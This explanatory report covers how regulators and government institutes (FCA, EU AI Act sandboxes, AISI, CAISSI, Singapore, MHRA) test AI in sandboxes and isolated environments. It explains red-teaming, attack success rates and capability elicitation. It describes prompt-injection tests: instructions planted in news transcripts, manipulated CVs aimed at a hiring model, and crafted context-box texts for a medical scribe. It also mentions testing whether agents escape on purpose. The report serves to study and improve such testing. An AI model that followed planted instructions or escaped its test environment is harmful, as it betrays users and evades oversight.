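# Government and regulator sandbox testing of AI: how it is designed, how red-teaming works in it, and how findings reach policy

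## Two kinds of sandbox, and what red-teaming adds to them

Governments test artificial intelligence in two very different settings, both called "sandboxes". A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a regulator supervises a limited trial of an innovative product under agreed terms. A bank might use one to try an AI adviser on a few hundred customers, with a cap on the number of users and a plan for stopping early. In software engineering, a sandbox is an isolated computing environment where a program can run without reaching outside systems. To test whether an AI model can break into a company's network, a government laboratory builds a dummy network in such an environment and has the model attack it. Using "sandbox" only for the regulator's programme and "isolated test environment" for the engineers' kind avoids confusion.

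Either kind of sandbox can exist without the other. A product in a sandbox programme often runs on its maker's own computers and deals with real customers. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), a Singaporean programme, provides no software environment, so testers work inside the firm's systems or their own. Conversely, the people running an isolated test environment may be researchers with no power to approve or ban anything.

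Isolated test environments are mostly used to test models, especially frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), while sandboxes are mostly used to test applications. An application is a product that a firm builds on a model for a particular use, with its own instructions, data and safeguards.

### From money transfers to chatbots

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the UK, proposed a regulatory sandbox in November 2015 and opened it to applications in June 2016. A firm had to show that its idea was genuinely new and could benefit consumers, and that it was ready for a live test and needed one. Each accepted firm got a case officer and, where necessary, some relief from the rules: a restricted licence, a waiver, guidance on its own case, or a letter ruling out enforcement action. After the test, the firm had to give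 the FCA a final report.

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) covers the first two intakes. The regulator received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 firms began testing. One of them sent money from Britain to South Africa by converting pounds into a digital currency and then into rand. Every transfer arrived within an hour, the fastest in about two minutes. In many such tests, the FCA made the firm guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. This safeguard cost little and worked because everybody could identify the main danger beforehand.

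Other countries and regulators took up the idea. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* cites a 2025 count of more than 60 sandboxes for data, AI or technology, including 31 national AI sandboxes. (The Forum dates the British launch to 2015, the year of the proposal.) Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, written for the European Parliament's research service, explains that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires every member state to set up or join at least one AI sandbox, though firms enter by choice.

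AI does not quite fit the old pattern. It is easy to check whether a transfer has arrived, but a language model can give different answers to the same question, and no firm can list all the bad ones in advance. Watching ordinary use is sometimes enough to find problems, but some failures appear only when someone tries to cause them. The Future of Privacy Forum describes an example of the first kind, in which France's data protection authority worked with the public employment service on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. The authority recommended standard prompts that steer users away from typing in personal data, as well as filters for sensitive terms.

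In 2025 the FCA asked for views on AI Live Testing, a new programme for AI in financial services, and got 67 responses from firms and experts. According to the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), a significant number of them wanted rigorous stress-testing, including against adversarial inputs. Many argued that every AI model has weaknesses that tests miss and that appear only in use.

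### The engineers' version

The isolated kind is older. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993), Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues described a way to stop a distrusted piece of a program from damaging the rest. They loaded its code and data into a separate portion of the program's memory, then altered the code so that it could not write or jump to an address outside that portion. The distrusted piece ran slightly slower, but it could exchange data with the rest of the program much faster than if they had separate address spaces. The survey *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing* credits Wahbe with popularising the term "sandbox" in this field, though it traces one earlier use to 1990.

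The same survey defines a sandbox as an enclosure and a security policy that the enclosure imposes on the software inside. The FCA's programme has roughly the same structure, but it sets customer limits and grants waivers instead of restricting memory addresses.

AI agents, which are models that can act through software tools, make the engineers' old problem harder because nobody knows exactly what commands an agent will issue. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, published its own tools for isolating agents during tests in August 2025. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a setup in which AISI's testing software runs outside the isolated environment and sends in the commands that the model requests. Testers can restrict which tools a model may use and limit its access to the host machine and the network. At that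 point, AISI worried mainly that an agent would damage infrastructure by accident, but it was also increasingly testing whether agents could escape on purpose.

An enclosure of either kind only limits the damage. Somebody still has to find the fault.

### What red-teaming is

Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or software look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or cause harm. The name comes from American war games, in which "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams". Computer security specialists adopted the term for exercises in which skilled hackers imitate an attacker and try to get into a particular network. People working on AI then took it from computer security and used it more loosely, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts in its summary of a workshop on AI testing. Participants generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial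 methods and that it has no established best practices yet. Some practitioners dispute that it has to be adversarial, because the label now also covers safety tests in which nobody plays an attacker.

Suppose a lender runs a customer-service chatbot, and testers want to know whether it will reveal one customer's balance to another. The chatbot is the *target*, the model or application under test. Each message that a tester writes or software generates to draw out the forbidden behaviour is an *adversarial prompt*. The *judge*, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides whether the reply counts as a failure.

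If the chatbot replies with a balance, a judge without the account records can't tell whether the figure is real, which would be a data leak, or made up by the model, which would be a different fault with a different repair.

If the judge marks 6 of 200 attempts as failures, the *attack success rate* is 3%. A *finding* is a recorded weakness, together with the evidence for it and the conditions under which it appeared, so the rate alone is not a finding. The lender's engineers also need to know which prompts worked, on which version of the chatbot, and how often each one works when repeated.

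The choice of target matters as much as the prompts. CSET points out that most exercises cover a model in isolation, while many of the harms that worry policymakers come from the system around it. Testers who examine only the model beneath the lender's chatbot will miss any fault in how the chatbot fetches account data.

Red-teaming can show that a weakness exists, but it cannot show that none does, so CSET recommends treating a result as a snapshot under specific conditions. Red-teaming also doesn't fix the weaknesses it finds, though people tend to hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards.

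### Benchmarks and capability elicitation

Government institutes run two other sorts of test that look much like red-teaming from a distance.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. AISI maintains a public collection of more than 200 evaluations, many of them benchmarks in coding, reasoning and other skills. In June 2026 it added RealityTest, which checks in five languages, in text and speech, whether AI systems disclose what they are when a user asks. Because every model faces the same tasks in a benchmark, AISI can compare scores across models and repeat the test in later years. Red-teaming results are harder to compare, because a red-teamer who gets a refusal rewords the request and tries again, so two exercises rarely follow the same course. A low attack success rate may mean that the system resists attacks well or that the tester didn't think of the ones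 that would have worked.

Capability elicitation tests what a system can do at its best. To help it perform well, testers may give it better instructions, more tools and several tries, or use a version without safeguards. Red-teamers who test safeguards want to know whether they prevent users from getting at those capabilities.

The distinction matters for policy. If thorough elicitation finds that a model lacks the knowledge to help an amateur make a chemical weapon, a broken safeguard is little more than an embarrassment, but if the model has that knowledge, one dependable way around the safeguard is serious, even when 99 attempts in 100 fail. The worst mix-up happens when testers run an elicitation test on the guarded model, collect refusals, and report that the model is incapable. It may be capable but well guarded, in which case the risk returns once someone gets past the safeguards.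 As a partial remedy, CSET suggests that exercises testing safeguards always include an unguarded version of the model for comparison.

Officials understandably confuse these three tests. CSET finds that even specialists often use "red-teaming" and "elicitation" interchangeably. The same institute tends to do both on the same models and publish the results together. In a single post in May 2024, for example, AISI reported on leading models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities and on how well their safeguards worked. The techniques also overlap, since an elicitation team that has only the guarded model must first get past its refusals. Finally, all three tests can produce a percentage, so an official who sees "40%" in a summary needs to know whether it is the share of exam questions the model got right, the share of dangerous tasks it completed when given as much help as possible,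 or the share of attacks that got through.

### Who tests what

The main public bodies can be grouped fairly clearly by what they test. In Britain, the FCA and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) test products from firms. The second group of firms in the FCA's AI Live Testing began work in April 2026, and the FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027. It also runs a Supercharged Sandbox for firms that are still exploring and experimenting (FCA, 2025). The MHRA's *AI Airlock*, a sandbox for AI medical devices, took four products in its pilot and seven innovators in a second phase that finished in May 2026. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* presents seven case studies and recommends rule changes, but it is not formal guidance.

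AISI and its American counterpart concentrate on models. The US centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025 and has been called CAISSI since October 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's remit covers voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that have signed agreements.

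| Body | What it tests | Is participation voluntary? | What document comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU national authorities | AI systems, typically applications, including high-risk ones | Yes for firms; the member state must provide a sandbox | An exit report, in which the regulator records what was done and learned; Spain's authority has also issued general guidelines |
| EU AI Office | General-purpose models on the EU market | No; the office has legal powers to evaluate them | Requests to the provider for information or corrective measures |
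| AISI (UK) | Frontier models and agents | Yes | Technical reports and blog posts, benchmarks, open-source tools |
| CAISSI (US) | Frontier models, American and foreign | Yes for companies that sign agreements | Published evaluations of some models; draft guidance on testing |
| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), with the AI Verify Foundation | Applications that use generative AI | Yes | A case study; the test results stay confidential |
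| MHRA (UK medicines regulator) | AI medical devices | Yes | A programme report with case studies |
| FCA (UK financial regulator) | AI applications in financial services | Yes | An evaluation report on the programme |

In the United States, testing is not always voluntary for the developer. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer has no say in whether a government tests it. The centre has assessed at least two such models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

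Publication is less consistent than the last column suggests. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The path of a finding

A weakness in an AI system can lead to change only after seven stages: access, environment, prompt, response, judgement, report and decision.

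The lender first gives testers access and decides whether they see only the chat window or also the instructions and the model behind it. If they test a copy of the chatbot with invented accounts, a leak harms nobody, but they then have to show that the live version behaves the same way. The testers send their prompts and save each full response with the chatbot version and settings that produced it. The judge compares the responses with the account records to separate real leaks from figures the chatbot made up.

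The report's contents depend on who will read it. The lender's engineers need the prompts that worked. A regulator may want to know how many attempts the testers made, what they left out, and whether similar chatbots at other lenders are likely to have the same fault. According to the AI Verify Foundation, results in Singapore's sandbox stay with the firm and the tester unless one of them asks to share them, so the regulator may never see them. The public case study covers the risks, the methods and the thresholds for a good or bad result.

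In the last stage, the lender and the regulator may each have a decision to make. The lender can repair the chatbot, narrow what it does or withdraw it. The regulator can let the trial continue, add a condition, or write guidance for the whole industry. If the regulator receives only "3% attack success rate", with no version number and no account of how the judge worked, it cannot tell next year whether the repair held.

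## How an EU regulatory sandbox works, from application to exit report

Suppose a small company in Lisbon has built a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates for employers. The tool runs on a language model licensed from a larger developer. Under the AI Act, software that filters job applicants is high-risk, so the company must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. In this assessment, the provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a system and markets it under its own name) shows that the system meets requirements that include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. Depending on the system, the provider does this alone or brings in a notified body, an independent assessor designated by the state. A sandbox lets the company work through the requirements with a regulator first.

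Claudio Novelli and colleagues, whose work Marcelin summarises, split such a sandbox into pre-testing, testing and post-testing. Its designers have to decide who may enter in the first phase, how closely the tests should resemble real use and oversight in the second, and how a firm gets from the exit to a quicker conformity assessment in the third. Novelli and colleagues want the entry rules to admit firms at different stages and put them on different tracks, since a rough prototype needs different help from a product that is nearly ready for sale. By contrast, Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, argues that prototypes belong in a laboratory or testbed and that a sandbox is most useful for checking a nearly finished system against the law.

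### Which sandbox, and when

The Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The EU published the amendments as Regulation 2026/1744 on 24 July 2026, and they were due to take effect three days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

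The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for hiring tools, which now apply from 2 December 2027. That leaves four months between the two dates, and a regulator may take three months to answer an application. If Portugal opened its sandbox on the last permitted day and the company applied that morning, the answer could come as late as 2 November. The company could still use the sandbox for a product that it plans to launch in 2028, but a firm that wants to sell a new high-risk system as soon as the rules apply needs a sandbox that opens early. (A tool that is already on the market by then generally escapes the rules until its design changes significantly, so the company might also be tempted to skip the sandbox and launch before December.)

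Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, may open its own sandbox for systems it supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms or search engines. The Lisbon company licenses its model from another developer, so it needs a national sandbox. If that developer released a rival hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise it. The Office also has a separate power to evaluate the model.

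The law firm CMS, writing about the proposed Omnibus, expected the EU-level sandbox to run from 2028. The final text sets no start date. Under it, the Office "may" establish the sandbox, with priority for start-ups and other smaller firms, but is not required to.

### Getting in

Article 58 of the Act leaves the detailed entry rules to an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation that the Commission adopts after a committee of member states votes on it. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 and collected comments until 13 January 2026, as announced in the European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes*. It had not adopted the act when Marcelin wrote in April 2026, and there was no public sign of a final version by early December. The draft needs changes because it still has the old 2026 deadline and because the Omnibus now requires the act to cover the governance of sandboxes,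 including the role of data protection authorities and coordination between countries.

For now, the best guide to what the Lisbon company would face is the European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025). Under the draft, any provider may apply with a system that is not yet on the market or that it is about to modify substantially. The company may apply together with an employer that intends to use the tool. This would help the testers, because an employer's own settings and job descriptions affect how the tool ranks people.

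The regulator then weighs the application against at least five criteria: whether the company has a specific regulatory or practical problem that calls for a sandbox, how much regulators could learn from the case for the rest of the sector, the project's public benefit, its maturity and economic viability, and how innovative the system is. The company can appeal against a refusal. Small firms get priority and pay only exceptional costs that the regulator could not reasonably have expected from the plan. Larger firms may have to pay a fee, and a firm with no office in the EU must pay one and appoint a representative who can be held liable.

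Some of these criteria require judgements that regulators have little training to make. In March 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned in its comments on the draft that authorities may find it "complex or even impossible" to assess economic viability. It also pointed out that the AI Act contains no such test. Ahern has a similar worry about judging innovativeness, which invites the complaint that regulators are picking winners. Spain nevertheless gave innovation or technical complexity 20 percent of the marks in its first call for applicants.

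The criteria also affect what red-teamers can learn. A regulator that favours mature products will see systems with most of their safeguards in place, so attacks on them give some evidence about the version that customers will get. But a fundamental flaw costs more to fix at that stage.

### The sandbox plan

Once the regulator has accepted the company, the two agree on a sandbox plan. The draft requires it to cover:

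- the company, the system and the timetable, including an end date
- the objectives and scope of the work
- the legal requirements that the company and regulator will examine
- whether the system processes personal data
- safeguards, and a procedure for reporting serious incidents where the risks call for one
- any trial in real-world conditions

Before the Omnibus, the Act treated the plan for real-world trials as a separate document. The amended Article 57 makes it part of the sandbox plan, which saves the company some paperwork. The company and the authority can agree to change the plan later. The company should mark confidential information at this stage, because under the draft the authority may presume that it can disclose anything the plan does not mark as confidential.

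Personal data may be the hardest item for a hiring tool, since CVs are full of it. Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only to develop certain systems in the public interest. Ahern suspects that the conditions are too burdensome to attract many firms, even those with eligible systems. A commercial hiring tool probably would not qualify, so the company would need another legal basis under ordinary data protection law. The EDPS asked the Commission to say explicitly in the implementing act that participants outside Article 59 need another legal basis. The EDPS also wanted each plan to list the categories of personal data that the project may process. A data protection authority must help supervise the project's use of personal data.

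Tests for discrimination need especially sensitive data. To check whether the tool ranks candidates of one ethnic origin below equally qualified candidates of another, testers must know each candidate's ethnic origin. The Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data, under strict safeguards, where they need it to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to the organisations that use the systems. Using invented CVs would avoid many data protection duties, but they may lack the oddities of real ones.

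### Where adversarial testing comes in

Articles 57 to 59 of the EU AI Act do not mention red-teaming. Article 58 comes closest, with a provision that sandboxes should help develop tools for testing qualities such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Ahern finds "scant detail" in the Act on testing methods beyond a choice between a supervised simulation and a small real-world trial with a sample of users.

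The draft implementing act's list of what a sandbox plan must contain has no entry for test methods, but the AI Act's definition of the plan, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, includes "methodology". So the company and the regulator have to write down how they will test, but they can decide whether any of the testing is adversarial.

The Omnibus mentions red-teaming in connection with its ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles) confirms that the ban does not stop legitimate red-teaming to check whether a system complies. This protects people who test image generators from breaking the ban through their tests, but it does not require anyone to red-team a hiring tool.

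An applicant might try to get a better rank from a hiring tool by adding text to a CV that is meant for the model and not for the recruiter. If the plan commits the company only to "assess robustness", the company could run a few hundred ordinary CVs, check that the rankings stay stable, and truthfully report that it did what it promised. A more useful plan would specify the version of the tool under test, who writes the manipulated CVs and how many, and how large a jump in rank counts as a failure. It would also require a second round of testing after any repair.

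The draft requires regulators to publish the benchmarks and testing tools from their sandboxes, as long as these have proven relevance for compliance and do not infringe intellectual property. The next regulator that admits a hiring tool could then reuse a set of manipulated CVs from the Lisbon project. Developers could also train their systems to pass the test if the whole set were public, so the regulator publishing it would be wise to hold some cases back.

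### Testing and suspension

The company can start with a simulation, in which the tool ranks old or invented applications and nobody's job depends on the result. Under Article 58, the regulator can also authorise a live trial if the two sides agree on safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights. An employer might run the tool alongside its usual hiring process and leave the decisions to its human recruiters. The Act's recitals also call for informed consent from people who take part in real-world tests.

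Unlike the FCA in its sandbox, the regulator can't waive the rules during the sandbox period. Laws on data protection, equality and consumer protection continue to apply, and the authorities that enforce them keep their powers. But the AI Act tells those authorities to use any discretion they have to support innovation. It is less clear whether the Act's own requirements bind a product not yet on the market. Ahern thinks they do, because there would be little point in shielding participants from fines under an Act that did not apply to them.

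If tests show that the tool ranks women below men with identical CVs and the company can correct this, the project continues. If the risk is significant and no effective remedy exists, Article 57 allows the authority to suspend the testing or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently, and requires it to inform the AI Office. The draft adds two grounds for suspension, a breach of the plan and a request from the participant. The EDPS criticised the draft for using "suspension" and "termination" loosely and for not making clear that the authority must also inform the AI Office of temporary suspensions. The EDPS also wanted the authority to consult other regulators, such as data protection authorities, about risks to fundamental rights.

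The threat of suspension protects applicants, but it also gives the company a reason not to look too hard for faults. Ahern expects some firms to avoid sandboxes for fear of what regulators will see "under the hood". The same fear could lead firms that do enter to attack their own products less thoroughly, so that they have fewer failures to explain. Fixing the number and type of attacks in advance would remove some of this temptation, as would having someone outside the company carry them out.

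### What the company gains and what it still owes

If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for infringing the AI Act. But a regulator can still declare that the company broke the law, and the company remains liable for damage its tests cause to others. An applicant who was denied a job because of the tool during a live trial could bring a claim under national or EU law. Ahern suggests compulsory insurance, which Britain chose for self-driving cars.

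The company must follow the plan to keep its protection, so it has to run any adversarial tests the plan includes. If the plan includes none, the company can keep the protection without doing any adversarial testing.

At the end, the company can receive two documents: written proof and an exit report. The written proof is meant for the notified bodies and market surveillance authorities that may deal with the tool later. The draft requires the proof to state which types of activity the company completed successfully, which legal requirements the project evaluated, and whether the project finished. The exit report contains the same information, along with the main regulatory questions, how the parties resolved them, any serious incidents, and lessons for similar cases. The company must receive the report within two months of finishing.

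Neither document certifies that the hiring tool complies with the Act. Article 57 requires authorities and notified bodies to take exit reports "positively into account" and to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent", which gives them much discretion. The required contents do not include the number of attacks, the success rate or the version of the system, though a regulator may add them.

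The authority needs the company's consent to publish the full exit report, but it may publish key findings that are not confidential. The EDPS asked whether the authority may publish these findings only when the company has refused consent, because the draft does not say. A market surveillance authority that later investigates the tool can ask the sandbox authority for further information. A weakness that testers found in the sandbox may therefore come up again years later, even if it was never made public.

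Providers can show compliance in other ways. European standards bodies write technical specifications, called harmonised standards, at the Commission's request, and a system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The sandbox offers no such presumption, and Ahern reports anecdotal evidence that larger firms with good legal advice may see it as duplicated effort. Providers can also run real-world trials outside a sandbox under Article 60, an option that the Omnibus extended to more kinds of product.

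But most of the standards do not exist yet. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updates. This makes a regulator's advice more valuable to the Lisbon company, but the regulator has no agreed benchmark for deciding whether a hiring tool is robust enough, so its advice may not match the eventual standard.

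### Spain's head start

Marcelin reports that Spain's sandbox opened in 2025, ahead of the deadline, and took in 12 high-risk systems, and that the country's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published guidelines drawing on the experience that December. The guidelines are meant to help providers apply the Act, including those that never entered the sandbox. This partly answers the common complaint that sandboxes take up a great deal of a regulator's time to help a few chosen firms. But twelve systems are a small base for general advice, and they went through the sandbox before the high-risk rules applied, so nobody yet knows how well the advice will work in an actual conformity assessment.

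To ease fears about trade secrets, Spain's rules also keep participants' commercial plans, intellectual property and data permanently confidential. Firms may be more willing to show regulators their weaknesses as a result, but outsiders then depend on the guidelines to learn what went wrong.

According to Ahern's count, cited by Marcelin and based on public information up to June 2025, Spain was the only member state with a running sandbox. Five others were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had not published detailed plans. These figures add up to 26, one short of the EU's 27 members. The count predates the Omnibus, which gave the slower countries another year.

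### Picking the easiest regulator

The draft's eligibility rules do not tie a firm to its home country, so the Lisbon company could apply to a sandbox in another member state. Ahern warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which firms compare regulators and apply to the one with a reputation for leniency. Governments that want to attract AI businesses have a reason to seek that reputation. Others may gain it unintentionally because they have not funded enough skilled staff to test systems properly.

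The EU is trying to coordinate its national sandboxes. The implementing act is supposed to give them all the same basic rules, and the draft tells national authorities to take account of templates from the European AI Board, on which every member state has a seat. The authorities also send annual reports to the Board and the AI Office. They must tell the Office about suspensions, which would make it harder for a firm stopped by one regulator to start again elsewhere unnoticed. The Omnibus encourages countries to share good practice and run joint sandboxes, which could spare small states from recruiting a full team of testers.

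Article 58 also requires participation in any national sandbox to carry the same legal effects throughout the EU, which may make the problem worse. The rule is meant to avoid fragmentation, but under it a report from the most lenient regulator counts as much as one from the strictest. Neither Article 58 nor the draft sets a minimum amount of testing, adversarial or otherwise, for a project to earn this recognition.

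The Commission's broader proposal of September 2026, a non-binding recommendation on sandboxes of all kinds, will not settle the matter either. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, reads it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on the text in early December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The text covers entry conditions, liability, cross-border trials and procedures for stopping harmful experiments. Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, describes the proposal as a framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, and AI already has its own rules.

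Regulatory arbitrage, where firms seek out the most lenient sandbox, is still a prediction, based largely on experience with financial sandboxes and data protection law. When only one sandbox was running, firms had no other to choose. They also gain little from finding a lenient regulator as long as an exit report only speeds up the conformity assessment. Novelli and colleagues have suggested that firms leaving a sandbox should get a presumption of conformity, which would save them from repeating work and probably attract more applicants. It would also make a lenient regulator far more valuable to a firm with a weak product, so the EU would first need to agree on what every sandbox has to test.

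## How Singapore and the UK test AI products with regulators involved

Singapore and the UK have been testing AI products since 2024 and 2025, and some accounts of the tests are detailed enough to judge. Like the EU, neither country has settled the minimum a sandbox must test. The programmes differ most in who does the testing.

| | Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox | AI Airlock, second phase | FCA's AI Live Testing, second group |
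|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Firms with a generative AI application in use or heading for it | Seven makers of medical AI, out of 51 applicants | Eight financial firms with a proof of concept |
| Who tests | A specialist testing company | The maker, with advice from the regulator | The firm, with the FCA and its contractor Advai |
| On what data | Mostly test sets built for the application | Simulated data, plus real data kept apart from patient care | Live use |
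| For how long | Up to three months | About five months | April to the end of 2026 |
| Against which risks | Four standard ones, plus the firm's own | Those raised by one regulatory question per product | Risk management, governance and monitoring |
| What comes out | A case study without results | A case study with results, written by the maker | An evaluation report |

### Singapore finds each firm a tester

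Singapore began with a pilot in February 2025. It brought together 16 testing firms and 17 organisations that used generative AI, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore. The organisations' applications included chatbots, translation and code generation. Almost all were already in production, mostly with people checking the output.

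Participants rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for unsafe content. Most wrote test cases for their own application, and many added red-teaming or simulations to cover unusual situations. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS, quoted by the AI Verify Foundation, called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part" compared with knowing which tests to run and how to interpret the results.

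The pilot became a permanent sandbox on 7 July 2025. To join, a firm needs an application that would teach the organisers something new, such as an AI agent or an industry that the pilot did not cover. This makes sense for a programme meant to inform future testing standards, but a firm with a common product such as a customer-service chatbot may struggle to get a place, even if the product badly needs testing.

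Firms start from the Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines that covers four risks: hallucination (made-up output), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. They can leave out any of the four, though the organisers ask them to explain why. They can also add other risks, such as unfair treatment of customers or a breach of industry rules. The organisers offer free testing software but do not require firms to use it.

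The sandbox gives no regulatory approval. Singapore's other regulators may take part, at least as observers, but the AI Verify Foundation lets firms exclude them. In this respect the programme is closer to a matching service than to a supervised trial. The option to exclude regulators may make firms more willing to let testers look for serious faults, since nobody with the power to punish the firms will see the results. But testers, who may charge for the work, hope to win more of it, so they have a reason not to upset their clients. The Foundation has since announced an accreditation programme for testers, which should at least help firms identify competent ones.

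In one published case, the testing firm AIDX ran adversarial tests on an application from ST Engineering, a Singaporean technology and defence group. The application analyses news and other media for misinformation and predicts how audiences will react. According to the AI Verify Foundation, AIDX used ten attack methods to generate adversarial prompts and placed them inside neutral-looking news transcripts. It did this because a hostile article could contain instructions to the model even if the analyst who uploaded it meant no harm. A language model judged whether the application had followed the planted instructions, and people reviewed all the outputs before the final report.

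AIDX ran the same tests with two commercial guardrails, which are filters meant to block harmful inputs and outputs. It spent 29 working days on the project and ST Engineering spent 18, including about seven on defining what counts as a bad analysis and collecting samples. Because AIDX could only test the application from the outside, it could not always tell whether the model, the surrounding software or the guardrail was responsible when the application refused or returned nothing.

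The case study leaves out the application's pass rate and which guardrail did better. Another company that analyses news could copy the method, but would have to repeat the work to find out whether either guardrail is worth buying.

### The AI Airlock

The MHRA publishes more about its AI Airlock, which began with a pilot that ran from April 2024 to March 2025. The regulator received 40 applications and accepted five projects, four of which finished, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*. In one of the four, Automedica looked at whether a language model is easier to regulate when it draws its answers from a verified knowledge base.

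The second phase grouped its seven products under three questions: how to keep an AI product within its intended purpose, how to measure the performance of AI diagnostic tests, and how to manage updates and monitoring after launch. The MHRA describes three testing environments. In a "simulation", experts discuss scenarios in a workshop. In the "virtual" environment, the maker runs the product on controlled data. "Real-world" testing takes place in the intended setting but is kept separate from decisions about patients, so it is not a clinical trial.

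Four of the seven products went through only the workshops. One was Nu, a chatbot from the digital healthcare company Numan that coaches people on its weight-loss programme. Numan wanted to know which new features would turn a wellness product into a medical device. Participants had no trouble with general advice on diet and exercise, but they changed their minds once the imagined chatbot explained a user's own blood results. They also gave disclaimers much less weight when they saw a concrete product than they had in the abstract. These findings are useful to a regulator writing guidance, but they are not evidence of how often Nu gives bad advice.

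NHS England's Safe Summarisation, which drafts hospital discharge summaries, also had virtual and real-world tests. Its developers automatically scored summaries on qualities such as how complete they were and whether the source material supported them. Under the developers' plan for future updates, a new version cannot go ahead if its scores miss the agreed thresholds. The project found that scoring by a language model does not give enough assurance unless clinicians calibrate it. The third product built on a language model was TORTUS, and its maker's account is the most useful of the three on red-teaming.

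### A medical scribe under test

TORTUS transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to draft the clinical note, which the clinician must review. The clinician can add information by typing it into a "context box". TORTUS is a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class, so the company certifies it without an outside assessor. But if its notes start to contain diagnoses or prescriptions that nobody mentioned, the product may be influencing treatment, which would normally put it in a higher class. The company calls this "drift".

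The product already had two defences. The Context Guardrail screens whatever the clinician types into the box. The Shell compares the draft note with the transcript and the typed text, removes or rewrites unsupported statements, and rechecks the rewritten ones. TORTUS AI, the company, reports in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) that it switched each defence on and off and counted how many notes drifted.

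The company had 493 simulated consultations for the virtual test. Of these, 473 came from three public collections, and employees recorded the other 20 by reading transcripts aloud. The company's statistical analysis of drift covers 100 of the 493. Each time, the testers added a short text from the company's own red-teaming to the context box. Some texts were requests for a diagnosis and treatment plan, while others contained only details such as the patient's vitamin supplements. For the real-world test, a copy of the system reran real consultations in the background with the defences on and off, without storing the data or changing the notes that clinicians saw. The drift analysis covers 580 of these consultations.

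The judge was another language model, GPT-5.2. The company's software split each note into chunks and looked for those that the transcript did not support. For each unsupported chunk, the judge answered three yes-or-no questions: could it change a diagnosis, could it change a prescription, and could it affect a clinical decision in some other way? If any answer was yes, the whole note counted as drifting.

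| Defences switched on | Simulated consultations with drift | Real consultations with drift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| The Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

One note wrongly recorded that the clinician had advised the patient to seek medical help if symptoms got worse. Another stated that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos, though nobody had said so. That error could lead a later doctor to rule out an occupational lung disease. Both sentences look normal in a clinical note, so a busy clinician could easily miss them.

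The Shell clearly works. By the stricter count of chunks, it cut drift in real notes from 2.9% to just over 1%. The guardrail is harder to judge. It made a significant difference in the simulated consultations and none in the real ones. (The 30% in the table may be a misprint. For a yes-or-no measure, the rate determines the standard deviation, and the published figure of 0.49 fits a rate of about 40%, which would mean no improvement at all.)

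The MHRA attributes the difference to real users not trying to manipulate the system. Its expert committee concluded that manufacturers who rely on adversarial tests may prepare for attacks that rarely happen and miss the ordinary problems of real use. That is fair, but the real-world test could not have shown much about the guardrail either way. Clinicians typed something into the context box in only 15% of consultations, so the guardrail had nothing to screen in the other 85%. And although TORTUS AI describes its test texts as malicious, a hurried doctor might innocently ask the scribe to add a likely diagnosis.

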